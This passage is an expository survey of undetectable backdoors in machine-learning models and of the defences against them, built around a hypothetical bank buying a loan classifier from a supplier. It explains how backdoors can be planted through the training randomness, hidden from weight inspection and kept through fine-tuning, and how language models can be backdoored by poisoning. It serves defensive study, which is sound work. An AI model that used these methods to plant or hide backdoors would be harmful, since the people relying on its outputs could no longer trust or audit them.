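
If the first layer compresses d input values to k, any examiner's advantage is at most about √(k/d), apart from logarithmic factors. With 10,000 input values and k = 100, that is about 0.1. Unlike computational indistinguishability, this guarantee holds against unlimited computation, but it allows an advantage that is not negligible. Bogdanov and colleagues show that a simple test achieves an advantage of this order. The bank has only one model, but someone who inspected hundreds of independently trained models from the same supplier could therefore gradually build up evidence.

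The key lets its holder construct invariance-based adversarial examples rather than the usual kind. Given any input, the holder can produce a different input that gives almost the same output. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one pair of inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close. The backdoor's strength grows exponentially with the compression ratio d/k.

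Bogdanov and colleagues compared the backdoor key with three search methods in small tests of the first layer alone, which compressed 100 input values to between 10 and 30. The smallest gap between outputs that the search methods found was about 200 to 400 million times the gap that the key produced. The key had this large advantage at settings outside the range covered by the researchers' proof of statistical undetectability. They consider it plausible that efficient examiners still could not detect such backdoors.

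They also trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, to turn each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar pictures should get similar embeddings. A simple classifier using these embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. With the key, the researchers could visibly alter a picture of an ankle boot while keeping its embedding closer to the original's than a different ankle boot's embedding was.

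The conditions exclude most ordinary classifiers. A classifier with ten classes has to reduce its internal values to ten final scores, but the second condition doesn't allow later layers to discard information, so the experiment used embeddings. The proof also guarantees only that each input value changes by one step. A person would not notice this in a photograph, so the researchers enlarged the change. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, other work since 2024 extends undetectability to wider classes of models, either under stronger cryptographic assumptions or with mainly empirical support.

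Certificates against small changes don't address this kind of backdoor, because it keeps the output the same when it should change. If the bank used embeddings to recognise repeat applicants, the holder of the key might make two different applications look like the same one. Every robustness certificate for the network could still be valid, and the exclusion argument would not apply, because the backdoor never has to change an answer within the certified radius.

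## Removing a backdoor's effect without detecting it

The bank may be able to make any backdoor in Snoogle's loan classifier useless, even if nobody can tell whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes germs without anyone having to find them.

The simplest precaution is to limit what applicants can alter. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests accepting inputs only from authenticated web sources, which leaves an attacker less room to create an adversarial example. The bank could take an applicant's income from such a source, but the requested amount has to come from the applicant. Rounding that amount to the nearest thousand would erase the last digits, which Snoogle's profile-cleaning service changes. But if Snoogle expected the rounding, it could make the backdoor depend on other fields.

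### Smoothing by the user

The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors also proposes a defence, a form of randomized smoothing in which the user averages the model's scores on noisy copies instead of taking a vote. If the model h returns a score between −1 and 1, the smoothed score is

$$\bar h(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(x+\eta)\big], \qquad \eta \sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Goldwasser and colleagues proved two bounds for it:

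$$|\bar h(x)-\bar h(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{err}(\bar h) \le \text{err}(h) + 2L\sigma\sqrt d$$

Here distances are in the ℓ2 norm, err is the average absolute difference from the true score, and d is the number of input values. The first bound holds for any model, including one trained maliciously. The second holds if the true scores have Lipschitz constant L and inputs are spread uniformly over some region.

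The uniformity assumption matters because the noisy copies need to be typical inputs. A maliciously trained model can give any answer on inputs that never occur in practice without losing measured accuracy, and almost every noisy copy of a photograph is such an input. The bank can partly get around this by smoothing the model and measuring the smoothed model's error on past applications, since the first bound holds without the uniformity assumption.

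The noise has to be larger than the backdoor's change. Suppose a loan application has a smoothed score of −0.5, which means refusal. Snoogle has to raise the score by at least 0.5 to get the loan approved. The constant in the first bound, e√2, is about 3.84, so that bound rules this out only if σ is at least 7.7 times the length of the change. A direct calculation for normally distributed noise improves the constant to about 0.8, so a σ of 1.6 times that length is enough.

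More noise also makes predictions worse, as the second bound allows. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, L = d^(−3/4) and the model's error is ε. Setting σ to εd^(1/4) at most triples the error and protects binary inputs against a number of bit flips proportional to √d. But the constant of proportionality is so small that, if ε is 0.05, d has to reach about 9 billion before the theorem covers a single flipped bit, or about 17 million with the better constant. Experiments are more encouraging. Carlini and colleagues' denoising method lost only about 6 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet at its lowest noise level.

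A supplier who knows the noise level σ can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. The cosine backdoor, for example, can move an input with 3,072 values by 5.5, so removing its effect would require an even larger σ. But a random move of length 1 already makes that network's answer almost random, so this much noise would destroy its normal predictions along with the backdoor.

The bank has to do the smoothing itself, because Snoogle could add a backdoor to a classifier after smoothing it. The bank must also draw the noise itself. If Snoogle could predict the noise, it would know which points the bank was about to query and could prepare wrong answers there. By the paper's bound, estimating the smoothed score with 99.9% confidence takes about 152,000 evaluations to get within 0.01, or about 1,500 to get within 0.1.

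### Corrupting a whole neighbourhood

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues object that smoothing fails against some malicious suppliers. In their example, the US tax authority buys a model that flags suspicious tax returns, and the supplier builds in a secret list of people whose returns the model always approves or always flags.

For someone on the list, the supplier can make the model wrong on every input near that person's return, so the noisy copies get the wrong answer too. That region can be large without affecting anyone else. With 3,072 independent input values of standard deviation 1, two random inputs are typically about 78 apart, while noise with σ = 0.5 moves an input by only about 28. A supplier could therefore corrupt everything within a distance of 30 and almost never affect another real input.

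This is consistent with the 2022 theorem. The first bound still holds, so small changes hardly move the smoothed score. The second bound limits only the average error, which allows wrong answers on a few chosen inputs. The smoothed answer for a person on the list is therefore stable but wrong. Smoothing can defeat Snoogle's profile-cleaning service if the changes are small enough, but not a secret blacklist.

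### Self-correction

The 2024 defence avoids this problem by querying the model at random points that may be far from the given input. It builds on work from the 1980s on correcting programs that are wrong on a small share of inputs. It requires a known relation between the answers at different inputs.

Suppose the inputs are strings of bits and the true label f(x) is a parity: 1 if the number of ones in certain positions is odd, and 0 if it is even. The user doesn't know the positions. Let x + u be the string that has a one wherever x and u differ. Then, for every x and u,

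$$f(x) = f(x+u) + f(u) \pmod 2$$

For example, if the positions are the first, third and fourth, and x = 10110 and u = 01100, then x + u = 11010. The label of x + u is 0 and the label of u is 1, which add up to 1, the label of x.

Now suppose the user has a model that is wrong on 5% of uniformly random inputs. To label x, the user proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a uniformly random string u.
2. Ask the model for the labels of x + u and u, and add them modulo 2.
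3. Repeat this for 11 independent draws of u, and return the more common result.

Whatever x is, both u and x + u are uniformly random. The model is wrong on each of them 5% of the time, so a single draw gives the wrong result at most 10% of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least six of the 11 draws fail, which has a probability of at most

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{11-k} \approx 0.0003$$

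or 0.03%. This holds for every x, including one that the supplier chose in advance and surrounded with wrong answers. The supplier decides which 5% of inputs the model gets wrong, but cannot influence which strings the user draws.

### Which labels have enough structure

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call a defence secure if its output is essentially the same whichever accurate model the supplier delivers. The output has to match what some "canonical" clean model, chosen independently of the supplier, would have returned, even if that is not the true label. The user can check the delivered model's accuracy on a random sample, so the only security assumption concerns the data. The defence must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the user could just train one.

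They proved such guarantees for three kinds of labels, in each case assuming uniformly distributed inputs.

A user can remove a backdoor's effect without detecting it if the true labels are close to a Fourier-heavy function and the model is accurate enough. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, if bits and parities take the values +1 and −1. The function is Fourier-heavy if every non-zero weight has size at least τ. If the model is accurate enough, each of its weights is within τ/3 of the function's. Weights that are zero in the function then have size at most τ/3 in the model, and the others have size at least 2τ/3. A standard algorithm finds the large weights by querying the model, so the user gets the same list of parities from any sufficiently accurate model, backdoored or not. The user then estimates the weights of those parities afresh from trusted labelled data.

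The theorem covers shallow decision trees, which researchers believe are hard to learn from random examples alone. But it requires a very accurate model. For a tree of depth six on 64 bits, τ is 1/32, and the model's error rate can be at most about seven in a million.

**Linear labels.** For numerical labels, such as a credit score, the user draws two random points on a line through the input x, each on its own uniformly distributed over the allowed region. The user extends a straight line through the model's answers at these points to predict the label at x, repeats this with new points, and takes the median prediction. The number of queries does not depend on the number of input values n, and the basic version needs no labelled data. However, random points in high dimensions tend to be far from x and close to the region's edge, so extending the line magnifies small errors. For the defence's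 prediction to be accurate within δ, the model has to be accurate within δ/(20n) on most inputs, or δ/2,000 if n is 100. The supplier can still choose the prediction within ±δ. A refined version uses labelled data to remove any systematic bias, provided the noise in the true labels is benign.

**Polynomial labels.** The same method works when the labels are given by a polynomial of degree k, using k + 1 points on each line, but errors can grow by a factor of order (nk²)^k. With n = 100 input variables and k = 2, that factor is about 160,000, ignoring constants. Some growth is unavoidable if the user wants the true value. The functions zero and (1 − ‖x‖²)^(k/2) are almost equal on nearly all of a high-dimensional unit ball but differ by 1 at its centre, so a model that is accurate on most inputs may not be enough to tell which function is correct.

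None of these results covers image classification. No known rule gives the label of one photograph from the labels of random others, as the parity rule does for strings. The random queries would also have to look like real photographs, since a model with a 5% error rate on photographs could have a much higher one on other arrays of pixels. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also showed that, without assumptions about the data, querying the model cannot in general make the defence much more efficient than learning from random examples. They leave open whether real-world data often has suitable structure.

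*Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes a system that automatically searches for self-correcting relations. The system found them for common components of neural networks, such as the sigmoid function. But correcting a component's calculation does not correct a classifier whose weights were chosen maliciously.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who uses the delivered model unchanged but tries to recognise an input that sets off a backdoor. They define the problem as a game:

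1. The attacker chooses a data distribution and an honest classifier f from some class.
2. Chance draws an input x* from the distribution. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

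The defender sees the whole classifier and can use it to label random inputs. The trigger must be random for any defence to work, because an attacker who could also choose the trigger could make the honest and backdoored cases look alike.

| | Smoothing | Self-correction | Trigger game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the input under attack | Attacker | Attacker | Chance |
| Who chooses the data distribution | Nature | Nature | Attacker |
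| What the defender uses | Queries | Queries, sometimes with correctly labelled examples | The full model and examples labelled by it |
| What a successful defence provides | An answer that small changes hardly affect | Nearly the same answer from any accurate model | A correct decision on whether the input is the trigger |

A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible combination. To win, the defender trains new classifiers on random samples labelled by the suspect classifier, then compares their majority answer with the suspect classifier's answer on the given input. The samples must be small enough that most of them miss the inputs whose labels the attacker changed. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million,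 samples of about 200,000 inputs keep the defender's failure rate below about 1.5%.

Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with limited computing power can still win if the class is efficiently learnable. Defence is sometimes easier than learning. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check how many yes-or-no questions lead to the tree's answer. An answer that takes 30 questions to reach applies to about one input in a billion, so a moderately sized tree without a backdoor rarely takes that many for a random input.

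The main negative result is that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing on Boolean circuits of polynomial size. It assumes that one-way functions exist and that a program can be efficiently scrambled so that its inner workings reveal nothing beyond its behaviour. Large neural networks can represent such circuits, so under these assumptions no efficient defence works for every network.

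The positive results don't directly help the bank, because the game draws its trigger at random from ordinary data, while Snoogle's customers submit applications altered with a secret key.

### Proving how the model was trained

The bank could instead require a cryptographic proof that Snoogle followed an agreed training procedure. Such a proof can keep the weights and training data secret, but it is not enough if Snoogle chooses the random numbers. In the white-box constructions of 2022, the supplier can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the randomness. The deep-network backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues also differs from honest training only in how the supplier generates the first layer's random numbers. The supplier could therefore give a valid proof of every other step and still plant either backdoor.

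Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The bank can supply the random numbers, Snoogle can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, can generate them together. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a public source, a beacon run by the US standards institute NIST that publishes 512 random bits every minute. A user can combine these bits with other sources so that the result is random as long as one source is. The bank and Snoogle would have to fix the training procedure before the bits appeared. Otherwise, Snoogle could try many variants of the procedure and keep whichever suited it.

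The computation needed to certify training depends on what the certificate covers. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider proofs of every step impractical for large language models. They cite Kaizen, a 2024 system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image network. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take over 100 days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the computation by proving only updates to a small set of weights. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a fingerprint of the model at every update and replay randomly chosen updates to check them.

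| Method | What it certifies | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Each training step of VGG-11 | About 15 minutes per step |
| 2025 system cited by Liu and Sharma | Each step, for 10 million weights | Under 1 second per step |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Each update to a small set of weights | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| Liu and Sharma | A training run with 2 billion weights, by random replay | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
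| Liang and colleagues | The finished model's score on chosen inputs, for 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the operations measured |

The methods that need the least computation guarantee less. If a check did nothing but replay a random 1% of the updates, a supplier who cheated in one update would escape 99% of the time. Liu and Sharma also assume that the trainer cannot forge the program that signs the records. Their verifier has the model's starting weights, but the bank would still need to know that those weights were chosen at random. Liang and colleagues let an auditor choose test inputs after the trainer has committed to a model, then prove the model's score on them. This prevents the trainer from tailoring the model to the test, but an undetectable backdoor leaves such scores practically unchanged.

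A full proof may be practical for a small loan classifier, since 50,000 steps at one second each would take about 14 hours. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that verified training has a more basic limitation. It suits a client who needs only computing power. If the bank also relies on Snoogle's expertise to design the training procedure, a proof that Snoogle followed its own design gives much less protection.

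Snoogle might still supply the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors that an attacker installs only by choosing labels for some training examples. A secret rule decides which inputs set off the backdoor. The attacker can install it this way only if training can teach the model that rule. In that case, a defender with equally many labelled examples of triggers and ordinary inputs can run the same training and recover the rule about as well.

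Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when recovering the rule required solving a hard cryptographic problem. The result doesn't cover attackers who choose the weights or the randomness, so it complements certified training instead of replacing it. The defender also needs examples of triggers, which may be hard to get before an attack.

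### Why further training may not help

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that training a delivered model further can completely fail to remove a backdoor. Any network can be converted into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss. Gradient descent then never changes its weights, so any backdoor remains. A user who noticed that training had no effect would have good reason to be suspicious, and the theorem does not guarantee that anything stays hidden from someone who inspects the weights. The paper left open whether the white-box undetectable backdoors can also survive further training.

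Removal methods also have mixed results against ordinary backdoors, which come without such proofs. *TARE* (2026) found that after fine-tuning on clean data, attacks still worked an average of 1.5% of the time on one set of backdoored models and 36.9% on another. Against a second attack, fine-tuning and two other standard methods failed to remove the backdoor in any of eight training runs. One of these methods at first cleared none of 14 models, but it cleared 13 after the researchers corrected how they had prepared it. A user who doesn't know how the supplier installed a backdoor therefore cannot assume that further training has removed it, even if such training worked on other models.
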